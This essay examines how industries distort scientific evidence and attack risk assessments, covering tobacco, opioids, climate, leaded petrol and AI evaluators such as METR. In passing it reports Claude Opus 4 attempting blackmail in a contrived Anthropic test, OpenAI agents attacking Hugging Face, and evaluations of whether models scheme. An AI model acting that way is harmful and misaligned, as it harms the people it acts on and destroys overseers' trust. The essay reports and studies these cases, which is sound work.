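In their simulation, scientists compare a familiar action that succeeds half the time with a new one that succeeds slightly more often, perhaps 55% of the time. The scientists don't know whether the new action is slightly better or slightly worse, and each starts with a random degree of belief in it. In every round, those who favour the new action try it a fixed number of times and share the results with their neighbours. All the scientists then update their beliefs using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence.

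The policymakers in the model do no experiments. They start out sceptical of the new action, hear from some of the scientists, and update their beliefs by the same rule as the scientists. Weatherall and colleagues then add a propagandist, who sees every scientist's results and shows the policymakers only those that favour the familiar action. They call this selective sharing. The propagandist doesn't make up results or influence the scientists. Yet in many runs, the scientists all became at least 99% sure of the truth while the policymakers became nearly certain of the opposite.

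A small example shows why this works. Suppose a harm appears in 60% of users if a product is dangerous and in 40% if it is safe. A study follows n users and finds k cases of the harm. Each case is 0.6 ÷ 0.4 = 1.5 times as likely if the product is dangerous, and each user who stays well is 1.5 times as likely if it is safe. So the study changes the odds like this:

odds of danger afterwards = odds before × 1.5^(2k − n)

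Six cases among ten users multiply the odds of danger by 2.25, five leave the odds unchanged, and four divide them by 2.25.

Now suppose the product is dangerous and scientists can follow 200 users in total. If they run twenty studies of ten users, each has about a 17% chance of finding four cases or fewer, so on average about 3.3 of the twenty will point the wrong way by chance. If they run two studies of 100 users, the average falls to about 0.03. A campaigner would much prefer the twenty small studies. The table shows how belief changes for a reader who starts at 50%.

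| What the reader sees | Odds of danger multiplied by | Belief that the product is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Three studies with 4 cases each | 1.5^−6, about 0.09 | 8% |
| The same three, and three with 6 cases each | 1 | 50% |
| All twenty, with the expected 120 cases among 200 users | 1.5^40, about 11 million | over 99.9999% |

The reader whose estimate falls to 8% did the arithmetic correctly, and nobody falsified any data. But the reader doesn't know how many studies there were. If the product were safe, about 13 of the twenty studies would have found four cases or fewer. Someone who knew that the campaigner had searched all twenty and found only three such studies would have strong evidence that the product was dangerous. The same reasoning applies to the tests in an AI developer's system card.

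Weatherall and colleagues found that selective sharing works best when studies are small and the difference between the two actions is slight. More research, the usual remedy for uncertainty, can also help the propagandist if it comes from adding scientists. When each policymaker still listens to the same few scientists, a larger field mainly produces more misleading results for the propagandist to share.

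Delay can help the campaign too. Weatherall and colleagues describe the average change in a policymaker's belief in the truth as a tug of war:

belief next round = P × S × belief now

S, the scientists' pull, is always above 1, and P, the propagandist's pull, is always below 1. If P × S is less than 1, each round of debate moves the policymaker further from the truth, even as the scientists get closer to it.

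In another version, which Weatherall and colleagues call biased production, the propagandist runs his own experiments and publishes only the convenient ones. He does best by making the studies as small as possible. With enough money for 1,000 observations, he could run 1,000 studies of one observation each and publish only the failures. But readers may dismiss the results once they learn who paid. When other scientists already produce plenty of small studies, quoting them is usually cheaper and safer.

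Weatherall and colleagues also replaced the propagandist with a journalist who, to be fair, reported one result for each side in every round. The policymakers still moved towards the truth, but usually much more slowly than when the journalist reported everything, even though no one was trying to mislead them.

The makers of opioid painkillers used a few small studies in much this way. *The opioid industry's use of scientific evidence* (Gupta, Chernesky and colleagues, 2024) searched company files from lawsuits for 15 scientific articles. It found 3,666 documents that cited them in support of five inaccurate claims, such as that patients rarely become addicted to prescribed opioids. One of the 15 was a one-paragraph letter to a journal about hospital patients. Purdue, the maker of OxyContin, misdescribed it in a template letter for sales staff to use when doctors worried about addiction.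 Another article drew on a single patient's case to propose "pseudoaddiction", the idea that someone who seems addicted may only need more of the drug. Recommendations for doctors treating homeless people later repeated the idea.

Gupta and colleagues did not measure how many prescriptions these citations caused. The companies went further than the propagandist in the simulation, because they sometimes misreported the articles as well as selecting them. The simulated policymakers are also unusually gullible, since they never learn that one of their sources is choosing what to send. A competent assessment body searches for all the published studies on a question, so selective sharing is far less effective against it than against a busy minister. The search would not find studies that a company ran but never published.

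### Paying scientists who already agree

A company can also bias the published studies without corrupting anyone. *Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (Holman and Bruner, 2017) begins with a medical disaster. In the 1970s and 1980s, many heart specialists believed that drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats would prevent heart attacks. Bernard Lown of Harvard, who had proposed the idea, warned in 1979 that such drugs could also kill. He and his colleagues wanted to judge the drugs by whether patients lived longer, which would take years. Other researchers, including Joel Morganroth and Robert Winkle, measured whether the heartbeat became regular, which took days or weeks and made the drugs look good.

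Drug companies paid Morganroth and Winkle. When Winkle found signs of deadly side effects and began stricter tests, the companies cancelled his contracts. Morganroth kept publishing, and the companies had him chair a conference on how the Food and Drug Administration should judge the drugs. During the 1980s the quick measure became the standard one, even among researchers without industry money. In 1989 a randomized trial found that the drugs greatly increased deaths. Holman and Bruner cite an estimate that the drugs had killed tens of thousands of patients, and possibly hundreds of thousands.

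Morganroth had favoured the quick measure before any company paid him, so he could truthfully say that the money had not changed his mind. But the companies' funding affected which scientists could afford to do a lot of research, and the productive ones wrote the textbooks and sat on the official panels.

Holman and Bruner simulated a community of 20 researchers to check that this could happen even if everyone was honest. Treatment succeeds 45% of the time with the drug and 50% of the time without it, so the drug does harm. Each researcher uses a slightly different method, and some methods make the drug look better than it is. A company pays for extra trials by any researcher whose method overstates the drug's success rate by more than a set amount. Occasionally a researcher leaves, and the replacement learns a method from one of the others, most probably a productive one. Nobody changes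 a belief or a method because of money, but the more the company spent, the less often the community reached the right answer. The company could have this effect only because the researchers' methods differed to begin with.

Public money could make matters worse. Holman and Bruner added a government agency to their model that funded the most productive researchers. The agency rewarded those whom the company had already made productive, and the community did even worse. The agency helped only when it ignored company-funded trials when judging productivity. Holman and Bruner admit that such a rule would be unpopular because it means disregarding work that may be perfectly good.

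The simulation shows that a field can be biased even when its researchers are honest. It cannot show how often selection rather than corruption causes bias in practice, because Holman and Bruner excluded corruption from it. In the real case, the bias did not last, and researchers with industry funding played leading roles in the 1989 trial that exposed the drugs' harm. Still, selection may explain part of what Barnes and Bero found, and it fits the tobacco committee's choice of Little, whose views on heredity were genuine. Selection is also a problem for conflict-of-interest rules, since most of them focus on whether money influenced a particular person.

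### Company money in AI research

Abdalla and Abdalla looked for the same opportunity in computer science. They searched the websites and CVs of the 267 research professors in the computer science departments of MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Toronto for signs of funding from 14 technology companies, including Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI. The percentages below exclude professors who gave too little information to classify.

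| Professors | Had ever won a company grant or award | Had any financial tie, including past jobs and student funding |
|---|---|---|
| All | 77 of 149 (52%) | 125 of 148 (84%) |
| Working on AI | 48 of 83 (58%) | 75 of 85 (88%) |
| With a paper on AI ethics since 2015 | 19 of 33 (58%) | 32 of 33 (97%) |

The right-hand column has the more alarming figures but is less informative, because one student internship decades ago is enough to count. The middle column is a better guide to current influence, though it too covers a whole career. In that column, professors who wrote about the ethics of AI were no more likely than other AI professors to have received company money, which doesn't look like a special effort to buy ethicists. Technology companies also have ordinary reasons to fund computer science, such as finding people to hire, whereas tobacco companies had no comparable need for cancer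 biologists.

Abdalla and Abdalla say they cannot prove that technology companies intended to influence academics, because no court has opened those companies' files as courts opened the tobacco companies'. They claim that the money distorts research whether or not anyone intends it to. Their figures show how common the ties were in 2020, but they did not compare what funded and unfunded professors concluded about any risk, the comparison that made Barnes and Bero's study so damaging.

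They do report one case of direct influence, on a company's own staff. According to leaked documents, Google told its researchers to "strike a positive tone" and required them to consult its policy and public relations teams before publishing on certain subjects. The dispute over OpenAI's economic research involves a similar accusation. An outside professor with a grant has more freedom than an employee, so evidence about one is weak evidence about the other.

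The companies' role in the research has grown since 2020. Companies produced nearly 90% of the notable AI models of 2024, according to Stanford University's AI Index for 2025. Casper and colleagues note that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta were all among the 20 organizations with the most accepted papers at NeurIPS 2023, a leading AI conference. They argue that this involvement biases the evidence. They also object that some academics calling for "evidence-based" AI policy did not disclose their industry positions, but they do not measure any effect on findings.

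Researchers who study the risks of these models therefore depend on the developers even if they refuse their money. METR, the third-party evaluator that investigated the Hugging Face attack, takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, but it has depended on them for access to unreleased models and has accepted free computing credits. A developer could select evaluators by their conclusions, giving the next model to somebody else if it disliked what one had found, much as the drug companies dropped Winkle. To show that a developer had done this, a researcher would need to know which evaluators had asked for access, which had received it, and what they had found before.

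Barnes and Bero's study would also be hard to repeat for AI, because their 106 reviews all addressed the same yes-or-no question, while papers on AI risk address many different questions about models that companies replace within months. A fair test would take one narrow question, such as how much a given model helps a novice with laboratory work, and compare the answers by source of funding. The result might differ from the one for tobacco, since AI companies have published some of the most worrying findings themselves. Company money may affect the choice of subject more than the findings. Research into whether a future model might deceive its makers can be as sound as Hueper's work on asbestos, but a company may still prefer to fund it over research into how its present products affect jobs or children.

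### Philanthropic money in AI safety

Much of the research on extreme AI risks relies on a small group of wealthy donors. The largest has been Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, which mostly gives away the fortune of Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Others are Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, and Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. These donors also have ties to AI companies. In 2017 Open Philanthropy pledged $30 million to OpenAI and received a seat on its board. In 2021 Tallinn led the first large investment in Anthropic, and Moskovitz and Schmidt also invested.

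Holman and Bruner's mechanism can operate without a profit motive. A foundation that fears an AI catastrophe will naturally fund researchers who take the possibility seriously. Those researchers will publish more and train more students. In time, even if nobody exaggerates, the field may look more worried than it would have if the money had gone to a broader range of people. The bias would usually be towards finding risk, the opposite of a tobacco company's, and opponents can present it as manufactured alarm.

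The same mechanism would also operate if the donors were right. Researchers who worry about a neglected danger often cannot get money from anyone else, and a foundation that waited for the whole field to agree would fund the work too late. To show that donors had biased the findings, a critic would need evidence like that from the heart-drug case, where the companies favoured a method that gave wrong answers and dropped a researcher who abandoned it. The grants alone show only that donors could have biased the findings. Open Philanthropy's board seat gave it a say in how OpenAI was run, which is different from influence over research findings.

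Some newer schemes combine government, corporate and philanthropic money. In July 2025 the UK government's AI Security Institute announced the Alignment Project, a £15 million fund for research on keeping AI systems under human control. Its backers included Anthropic, Amazon's cloud business and Schmidt's foundation, as well as government bodies in Britain and Canada. Pooling the money makes it harder for any one backer to drop a researcher over an unwelcome result, but it does not help with subjects that all the backers would rather avoid.

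The shared assessments are linked to this money through Yoshua Bengio, who helps lead both. In June 2025 he launched LawZero, a non-profit that aims to build safer AI systems, with about $30 million from donors including Tallinn, Schmidt's foundation and Open Philanthropy. He disclosed the donors, and he had been warning about AI for two years before LawZero existed, so the money cannot explain how he formed his views. Anyone who wanted to discredit the assessments could still use it, because people can repeat a fact about a chairman's funding without reading what his panel wrote.

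## Attacking the assessment and its authors

In January 1993 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) released an assessment, dated December 1992, of the health effects of second-hand smoke on non-smokers. The agency concluded that second-hand smoke causes lung cancer, and estimated that about 3,000 American non-smokers died of it each year. It put second-hand smoke in Group A, its class for known human carcinogens, with asbestos, radon and benzene. For cigarette makers this was worse than another warning to smokers, because they could not argue that a waitress in a smoky bar had chosen the risk, as they could with smokers. The finding also gave governments a reason to ban smoking at work.

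Once the evidence was in print, the companies could no longer withhold it, but they could still try to discredit the assessment. The next day, the Los Angeles Times (1993) reported the first attempt, an accusation that the EPA had ignored contrary evidence. A complaint about a statistical choice lasted much longer.

### The 90% interval

The EPA pooled 11 American studies of women who had never smoked. Lung cancer was 19% more common among those whose husbands smoked than among those whose husbands did not (a relative risk of 1.19). The 90% confidence interval, the range of values reasonably compatible with the data, ran from 1.04 to 1.35. An interval that includes 1 leaves open the possibility of no effect. Most medical studies report a 95% interval, which is wider and so more likely to include 1. The industry accused the EPA of choosing the narrower interval to support a conclusion it had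 already reached.

EPA's *Setting the Record Straight* (1994) defended the agency's use of a 90% confidence interval. Researchers had already established that smoking causes cancer, so the question was whether second-hand smoke raised the risk, not whether it lowered it. A 90% interval leaves 5% of the probability beyond each end, and only the lower end matters for that question, so the chance of a false alarm is the usual 5%. The EPA had also used 90% intervals in its cancer assessments of radon, nickel and dioxin.

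Anyone can check how much the choice mattered, because the published interval contains enough information to work out the wider one:

standard error = (ln 1.35 − ln 1.04) ÷ (2 × 1.645) ≈ 0.079

95% interval = 1.19 divided and multiplied by e^(1.96 × 0.079), or about 1.02 to 1.39

So the American result would have narrowly passed the stricter test too. A few unfavourable studies could have changed that, which is why critics emphasised a 1992 study of Missouri women that appeared too late for the assessment and found no overall increase in risk. The EPA replied that the same study had found a significant increase among the most heavily exposed women, and that three other new studies also supported its conclusion.

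The agency's better argument was that its conclusion did not depend on the pooled American figure. The agency had 30 studies from eight countries, and chance could hardly explain how closely they agreed.

| Comparison | Studies | Found a higher risk | Statistically significant | Probability of so many significant results by chance, according to the EPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Husband ever smoked | 30 | 24 | 9 | Less than 1 in 10,000 |
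| Most heavily exposed women | 17 | 17 | 9 | Less than 1 in 10 million |
| Risk rises with exposure | 14 | 14 | 10 | Less than 1 in a billion |

These probabilities rule out luck, but not an error that all the studies shared. Smokers' wives might eat worse than other women, for example, and the industry suggested that fatty food explained the cancers. The EPA pointed to Japan, where people ate little fat and the risk still rose with exposure to smoke.

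The tobacco industry's advertisements addressed very little of this. They mostly repeated that none of the 11 American studies showed a significant increase by itself. That was true by the usual standard, but seven of the studies had fewer than 45 cases of cancer, too few to detect an increase of this size reliably. The propagandist in Weatherall and colleagues' simulation uses the same method, except that the industry was breaking up evidence the assessors had already combined. The campaign neither accepted nor disputed the rest of the assessment, including the EPA's estimate that second-hand smoke gave 150,000 to 300,000 small children bronchitis or pneumonia every year.

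R.J. Reynolds also ran advertisements that presented the Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, as having found the evidence weak. But according to the EPA, the service had taken no position; two of its economists had discussed the assessment in a paper on cigarette taxes, using material that the tobacco industry had largely prepared.

### The lawsuit and the WHO study

In 1993 tobacco growers and cigarette companies sued the EPA in North Carolina. In July 1998 the federal judge William Osteen annulled the assessment's chapters on lung cancer. He held that the agency had committed itself to a conclusion before doing the research, that it had not consulted industry representatives as the law required, and that it had moved from a 95% to a 90% confidence interval without explaining why. Opponents of smoking pointed out that Osteen had lobbied for tobacco growers in the 1970s.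 But he had also ruled against the industry in 1997, when he held that the Food and Drug Administration could regulate tobacco.

In December 2002 an appeals court overturned Osteen's ruling because he had lacked jurisdiction. The assessment regulated nobody, so it was not a final government action that a company could challenge in court. The appeals judges did not decide whether Osteen was right about the science or the consultation. For more than four years, the industry could truthfully say that a federal court had thrown out the EPA's findings, without having to win the scientific argument. That argument was largely over by the time the appeals court ruled. In June 2002 experts convened by the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), the World Health Organization's cancer agency, had concluded that second-hand smoke causes cancer.

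The companies had started working against IARC much earlier. In 1988 IARC began a large European study of passive smoking and lung cancer. Philip Morris soon organized a response by six manufacturers, according to *Tobacco firms sabotaged passive smoking study*, an article in The Independent based on documents released in an American court settlement. *Tobacco industry efforts subverting International Agency for Research on Cancer's second-hand smoke study* (Ong and Glantz, 2000) reconstructs the plan from industry documents and interviews. The companies would commission research to counter the expected result, influence press coverage, and lobby governments against new restrictions. Philip Morris planned to spend $2 million in a single year, plus up to $4 million on research, while IARC's study cost about $2 million over ten years.

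The study found a 16% increase in risk, close to the EPA's 19%, with a 95% confidence interval from a 7% decrease to a 44% increase. By itself, it could therefore rule out neither no effect nor a 40% increase. In March 1998, months before the full paper appeared, the *Sunday Telegraph* reported as official that passive smoking did not cause cancer. The World Health Organization had to issue a denial.

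Ong and Glantz have better evidence of Philip Morris's plans than of their effects, since journalists could have misread a non-significant result without the company's influence. Still, an expert committee that the World Health Organization appointed to study the documents concluded in *Tobacco Company Strategies to Undermine Tobacco Control Activities* (2000) that the companies had worked for years to subvert the organization, and that their efforts were "elaborate, well financed, sophisticated, and usually invisible".

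### The rewriting of chapter 8

A person makes a better target for a newspaper campaign than a statistical method does. In 1995 the climate scientist Ben Santer, of the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, was lead author of chapter 8 of the IPCC's second report, which dealt with whether anyone could yet detect a human effect on the climate. The report's summary cautiously stated that the balance of evidence suggested a "discernible human influence".

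Governments received a draft of the chapter dated 9 October 1995 and met in Madrid from 27 to 29 November to approve the summary and accept the chapters. Santer changed the text after the meeting. In the spring of 1996 the Global Climate Coalition, an alliance of oil, coal and car companies, accused the IPCC of "scientific cleansing". On 12 June the physicist Frederick Seitz repeated the charge in a *Wall Street Journal* article, *A Major Deception on Global Warming* (1996), and wrote that Santer would have to take responsibility. He quoted several deleted sentences, including the statement that none of the studies cited had shown clear evidence that greenhouse gases had caused the observed changes in climate. According to Edwards and Schneider, in *The 1995 IPCC Report*, Seitz claimed that the changes to the text broke the IPCC's own rules and removed hints of scientists' scepticism.

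Seitz had been president of the US National Academy of Sciences and chairman of the Marshall Institute. He had also overseen a medical research programme for R.J. Reynolds. Anyone could check his claim because it was about procedure, so his past did not make him wrong.

Santer did delete passages from the chapter. Some were in a closing summary, which he removed because the other chapters had a summary only at the front. He made other changes in response to governments' written comments and the discussion in Madrid. Nobody within the IPCC had objected to the changes. In RealClimate's *Reply to Energy Daily Article* (1996), the chapter's authors argued that IPCC procedures required them to respond to such comments. The IPCC's chairman, Bert Bolin, and two colleagues quoted the official American review of the draft, which called it essential that the authors "modify their text in an appropriate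 manner following discussion in Madrid".

But the rules did not clearly settle whether authors could alter a chapter after governments had accepted it. According to a published account quoted in *IPCC 1995 draft myths*, Santer made the changes himself and no one else reviewed the final version. A suspicious reader could also take the American comment as a government telling scientists what to write. *Hot Politics*, from the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank that opposes climate regulation, makes the accusers' best point, which is that the deletions were more than minor clarifications. The final chapter probably did sound more confident than the October draft, but that falls well short of fraud. Review is supposed to change drafts, and the published chapter still discussed the uncertainties at length. In an email that June, Santer (1996) wrote that he had fought to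 keep the sections on uncertainty when colleagues wanted to cut them as repetition.

Santer and 40 other scientists wrote to the *Wall Street Journal*, which edited the letter and dropped the names of the 40. A marked-up copy in *BAMS Open Letter* (Santer, 1996) shows what the editor cut and added. Seitz wrote again in August, and Santer repeated in *Reply to Seitz letter in the August 13, 1996 issue* (RealClimate) that the IPCC had authorized the changes and that he had made them for scientific reasons. By then he was also dealing with *World Climate Report*, a newsletter that he noted in *Email of July 30, 1996 to Lead Authors* (Santer, 1996) was funded by the Western Fuels Association, a group of coal-burning utilities. Santer spent much of the summer answering allegations of misconduct that take only an afternoon to make. In June he had written that he hoped any controversy would be about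 the science and not the scientists.

### Whether attacks make scientists more cautious

An attack on one assessment could have a larger effect if scientists wrote the next one with that attack in mind. *Seepage* (2015), by Stephan Lewandowsky, Naomi Oreskes and colleagues, argued that this happened in climate science, using the example of the supposed "pause" in global warming. From 1998 to 2012 the planet's surface warmed by about 0.05 °C per decade, compared with 0.12 °C per decade since 1951. Opponents of climate policy claimed that warming had stopped. The period began with an unusually hot year, and temperatures vary enough from year to year that such slow stretches are expected. Yet climate scientists adopted the word "hiatus", published many papers explaining the slowdown, and discussed it in the IPCC's 2013 report.

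Lewandowsky and colleagues suggested psychological reasons. Scientists whom opponents call alarmists may play down the risk to avoid confirming the label. A loud minority can make the majority think it is smaller than it is. And people who think a message doesn't affect them may still change what they say because they believe it affects everyone else.

Richard Betts of Britain's Met Office objected that climate scientists had studied the ups and downs from decade to decade long before bloggers noticed them, and for good scientific reasons. In 2016 a group of climate scientists, including Santer, who knew about doubt campaigns, argued in *Nature Climate Change* that the slowdown was real and worth explaining. Lewandowsky and colleagues show that scientists used their opponents' vocabulary, but not that this changed the scientists' conclusions.

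Keynyn Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues had made a related argument in *Climate change prediction* (2013). They compared earlier projections with later events and found that assessors had predicted too little change more often than too much, for example in the loss of Arctic sea ice. In 2007 the IPCC left a possible speeding-up of ice flow from Greenland and Antarctica out of its sea-level projections because the panel could not agree on how to estimate it. Brysse and colleagues called this tendency "erring on the side of least drama". They thought it came mainly from scientists' ordinary respect for restraint, and partly from fear of being called alarmist.

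The IPCC has sometimes overstated warming and its effects. In 1990 its central forecast was about 0.3 °C of warming per decade, but the planet has warmed more slowly. In 2007 it wrongly reported that Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035. And if scientists are cautious by training, they would have been cautious without any campaign. So there is some evidence of a bias towards caution, but much less that attacks cause it.

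Nobody has yet tested this for AI. A researcher could check whether the wording of findings in the International AI Safety Report becomes softer from one edition to the next when the evidence has not changed. There have been only two full editions so far, so there isn't much to compare.

### The backlash of September 2026

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could kill everyone, and his posts drew more than 100 million views on X within a day. Four days later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", that AI companies give outside evaluators such as METR the kind of access their own employees have. Many hostile posts about people who warn of AI risks, and about METR in particular, followed.

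In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, Johnston (2026) used AI tools and keyword searches to collect over 10,000 posts from dozens of accounts, and sorted them into nine lines of attack. These included tying AI safety to the "woke left", criticizing METR, arguing that existing liability law makes regulation unnecessary, and using the label "doomer cult" for effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with money and careers. All nine predated September, but each spiked right after Coxon resigned.

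Johnston found that accounts with ties to AI industry political groups, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and the White House did much of the posting and amplifying. He also found heavy posting by people with no known industry ties. A few were on the left and dismissed talk of danger as a sales pitch.

Johnston picked accounts because they were pushing the story, so he can't show what share of all critics they were or how much of the backlash came from industry. He infers coordination from ties and timing, and has no document like Philip Morris's plan. The timing proves little, because thousands of people will post about the same event in the same week without anyone organizing them. A later article from the same publisher, Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?*, offers evidence that some influencers were "likely" paid for posts that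 included attacks on "AI doomers", but those were separate campaigns.

Johnston is also a party to the dispute. OpenAI had subpoenaed him the year before, and he works for the Midas Project, which Obsolete's *OpenAI Says It's Not Responsible for the Leading the Future Super PAC* describes as an industry watchdog.

In 2025, while defending itself against a lawsuit by Elon Musk, who wanted to stop it from restructuring as a more conventional company, OpenAI subpoenaed documents from at least seven nonprofit groups that had criticized it. A sheriff's deputy delivered one subpoena to the home of Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at Encode, a small group that campaigns for AI regulation. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said that Encode had filed a brief on Musk's side, and that OpenAI wanted to know who was funding such groups and whether they were coordinating with Musk. Those are normal questions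 in a lawsuit. But Calvin said that Musk did not fund Encode, and that OpenAI had also demanded Encode's messages about a California AI safety law, which had little to do with Musk's case. Joshua Achiam, a senior OpenAI employee, wrote publicly that this didn't seem great.

Zeff (2025), in *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates*, reported that safety groups saw the allegations by Kwon and by David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, as intimidation. OpenAI's motive remains uncertain, but a small nonprofit has to pay a lawyer whatever the motive. These groups campaign and do not write risk assessments. The same demand from a company to an evaluator or a member of the UN panel would bear much more directly on the shared assessments.

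### The case against METR

METR writes assessments, and criticism of it ranges from serious to absurd. On 14 September, Bass (2026) claimed to have audited Anthropic's finances and wrote that "the evaluator is on Anthropic's payroll". Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic's AI safety watchdog conflicted* put the post's views at nearly five million but did not verify its claims.

METR says it has never taken payment for an assessment that names a company. Bass describes a less direct financial connection. Moskovitz moved his Anthropic shares into a charitable vehicle, and the shares have risen sharply in value. Bass argues that charities connected with Moskovitz support METR and would suffer if Anthropic failed. He values the shares at more than $7.7 billion. *Forbes* had estimated only that the stake was at most 0.8% of Anthropic, which is $7.7 billion at the company's $965 billion valuation,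 so Bass's figure matches the upper limit of that estimate, not a known value.

Other attacks were more personal. Blaze Media's *Anthropic entrusts its AI oversight to globalist cronies* (2026) cites as evidence that Amodei once shared a house with Paul Christiano, who led the research centre where METR began. Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) objects that METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, has supported open borders, though her opinion on immigration has no bearing on what OpenAI's agents did to Hugging Face. The Stanford Review's *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* treats the 91-page report that METR and the research group Redwood wrote on the agents' attack as part of a supposed plan to win support for slowing AI down, and traces the people involved through their past jobs, donations and forum accounts.

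Not all of this is smearing, because an author's ties are a reason to look for bias. But Bass and Blaze Media treat the ties as proof of bias. Barnes and Bero also started from authors' ties to industry in their study of passive-smoking reviews, but they then compared the authors' conclusions.

Some of METR's critics ask a better question, which is whether it is independent enough of the companies it assesses. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) quotes METR's admission that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works in a building that hosts some of them. An accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit. SE Gyges adds that Anthropic can end METR's access at any time. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) applies METR's conflict-of-interest policy to METR itself. METR asks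 its staff whether a reasonable outsider who knew all the details would trust the assessment materially less. Bak-Coleman asks readers to imagine that the companies were BP and Shell, and that charities with oil money had set up the evaluators.

The comparison is partly justified. METR's funders, according to Infobae's *Quién está detrás de METR* (2026), include Schmidt Sciences, the foundation of another Anthropic investor, as well as foundations with no obvious link, such as Packard and Pew. But Bak-Coleman is writing about whether the public can trust the arrangement, and does not identify a false finding. So far METR's findings don't suggest that it is beholden to the AI companies. Its account of the Hugging Face attack embarrassed OpenAI. Its record on Anthropic is more mixed. Zvi notes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that METR questioned the methods behind the company's risk report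 but agreed that the risk was low, which either an honest or a timid evaluator could have concluded.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators*, published on 15 October 2026, announced that a METR team had begun work with employee-like access. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reported that six METR employees had office space and company computers, and that METR could publish without Anthropic's approval, apart from limited redactions. This arrangement addresses the fear that Anthropic would suppress a bad result, but not the complaint that the company chose its own inspector.

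### Fair and unfair use of a limitation

SE Gyges could quote METR against itself because METR had been candid. Honest assessors list the weaknesses in their work, and their opponents can cite any of them.

In July 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute criticized "scheming evaluations", which test whether a model will deceive people or work against them. Its researchers wrote that many of these tests relied on anecdotes, lacked control conditions and led to exaggerated claims. The institute wanted better tests and was not telling people to stop worrying, but Sacks took the criticism as proof that the method was "effectively designed to grab headlines", as Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* reported. He had a point about the best-known example, Claude Opus 4's attempts at blackmail. Anthropic's researchers had set out to produce blackmail and closed off the model's other options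 until it happened, which most news stories did not make clear. The setup weakens any claim about how often a model would blackmail someone in ordinary use, but not the finding that the model could do it.

METR's best-known figures could be attacked in the same way. A model's "time horizon" is the length of the tasks it completes half the time, measured by how long they take a skilled person. In January 2026 METR listed time horizons of 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, released later in 2025. In March it corrected its method, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. In May it reported at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, but warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable because it had too few long tasks.

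A critic can fairly use this warning to argue that nobody knows whether Mythos Preview's horizon is 16 hours or 40, and that any claim about faster progress in 2026 that depends on that model is weak. It would be unfair to say only that METR has admitted its figures are unreliable, because the warning applies to the top of the scale, where the tests can still show that a horizon is long but not how long. Even if the correction took the full 20% off Opus 4.5's horizon, it would be 256 minutes, more than four times that of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. People who are alarmed about AI can also misuse the number by quoting "16 hours" as if Mythos Preview could reliably do two days of anybody's work, when METR tested mostly software tasks and required success only half the time.

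## Raising the standard of proof

A company can accept every number in a risk assessment and still block action by arguing that the numbers are not proof. Some uncertainty always remains, so whoever defines "proof" can ask for more evidence after each new study. The makers of leaded petrol used this argument for about fifty years.

### The Kehoe rule

Ethyl Corporation sold tetraethyl lead, a gasoline additive that stops engines from knocking. Several workers died of lead poisoning at the plants that made it, and Ethyl suspended sales in May 1925. Later that month, the US Surgeon General held a conference in Washington on the danger to the public. Everyone there agreed that the concentrated additive could kill, but they disagreed about what would happen when millions of cars left lead dust in the streets.

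According to the US Public Health Service's *Proceedings of a Conference* (1925), the Yale physiologist Yandell Henderson calculated that a person who spent ten hours a day in heavy traffic would breathe in about half a milligram of lead daily. An authority he cited thought one milligram a day would almost certainly cause poisoning. Joseph Aub of Harvard estimated that if all American petrol contained the additive, cars would scatter 50,000 tons of lead across the country each year. He was not certain this would poison anyone, but before sales resumed he wanted proof that it would not.

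Robert Kehoe, a Cincinnati doctor who advised Ethyl, wanted critics to prove that leaded petrol was harmful. He promised that the companies would stop selling it at once if anybody showed "an actual hazard", but said they would not discard such a useful product "on the basis of opinions". The historian Alan Loeb later named this the Kehoe rule. *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe's Paradigm of "Show Me the Data"* (Nriagu, 1998) draws on Loeb to explain why the rule suited Ethyl whether or not the fuel was harmful. Ethyl would have been right to sell the fuel if it was harmless, and if it was not, proof would take many years while the public bore the risk.

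The delegates asked for a committee of seven experts to report by January 1926, which left about seven months to study a poison that builds up in the body over years. The committee found "no good grounds for prohibiting" leaded petrol under proper regulation. It also warned that wider use might cause chronic disease that such a short study could not detect, and urged the government to keep investigating. The Public Health Service refused to pay for more research and took Kehoe's advice to leave the cost to the industry. Sales resumed in June 1926.

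For decades afterwards, most research on lead in the general population came from Kehoe's laboratory, which the lead industry had built and equipped. Kehoe found lead even in people with no known exposure and concluded that a certain amount was normal. Aub had already objected at the 1925 conference that his tests found no lead in the excreta of ordinary people. In 1965 the geochemist Clair Patterson estimated that typical Americans carried at least 100 times the natural amount. If he was right, Kehoe had been comparing exposed people with each other, a method that could easily miss a harm affecting everyone. By the early 1970s American cars were using more than 270,000 tons of lead a year, over five times Aub's figure.

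The government finally acted by dropping the demand for proof. In *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation*, Bridbord and Hanson (2009) describe how they drafted the EPA's 1973 limit on lead in petrol. The Clean Air Act allowed the agency to regulate an additive that "will endanger" public health, and the EPA decided that this did not require "irrefutable evidence of harm". Ethyl sued, but in 1976 a federal appeals court upheld the limit in *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency*, ruling that the agency could rely on "the inconclusive but suggestive results of numerous studies". Between the late 1970s and about 2000, the share of American children aged one to five with elevated blood lead fell by 98%. The health rule was not the only cause, because new cars also needed unleaded petrol to protect their catalytic converters.

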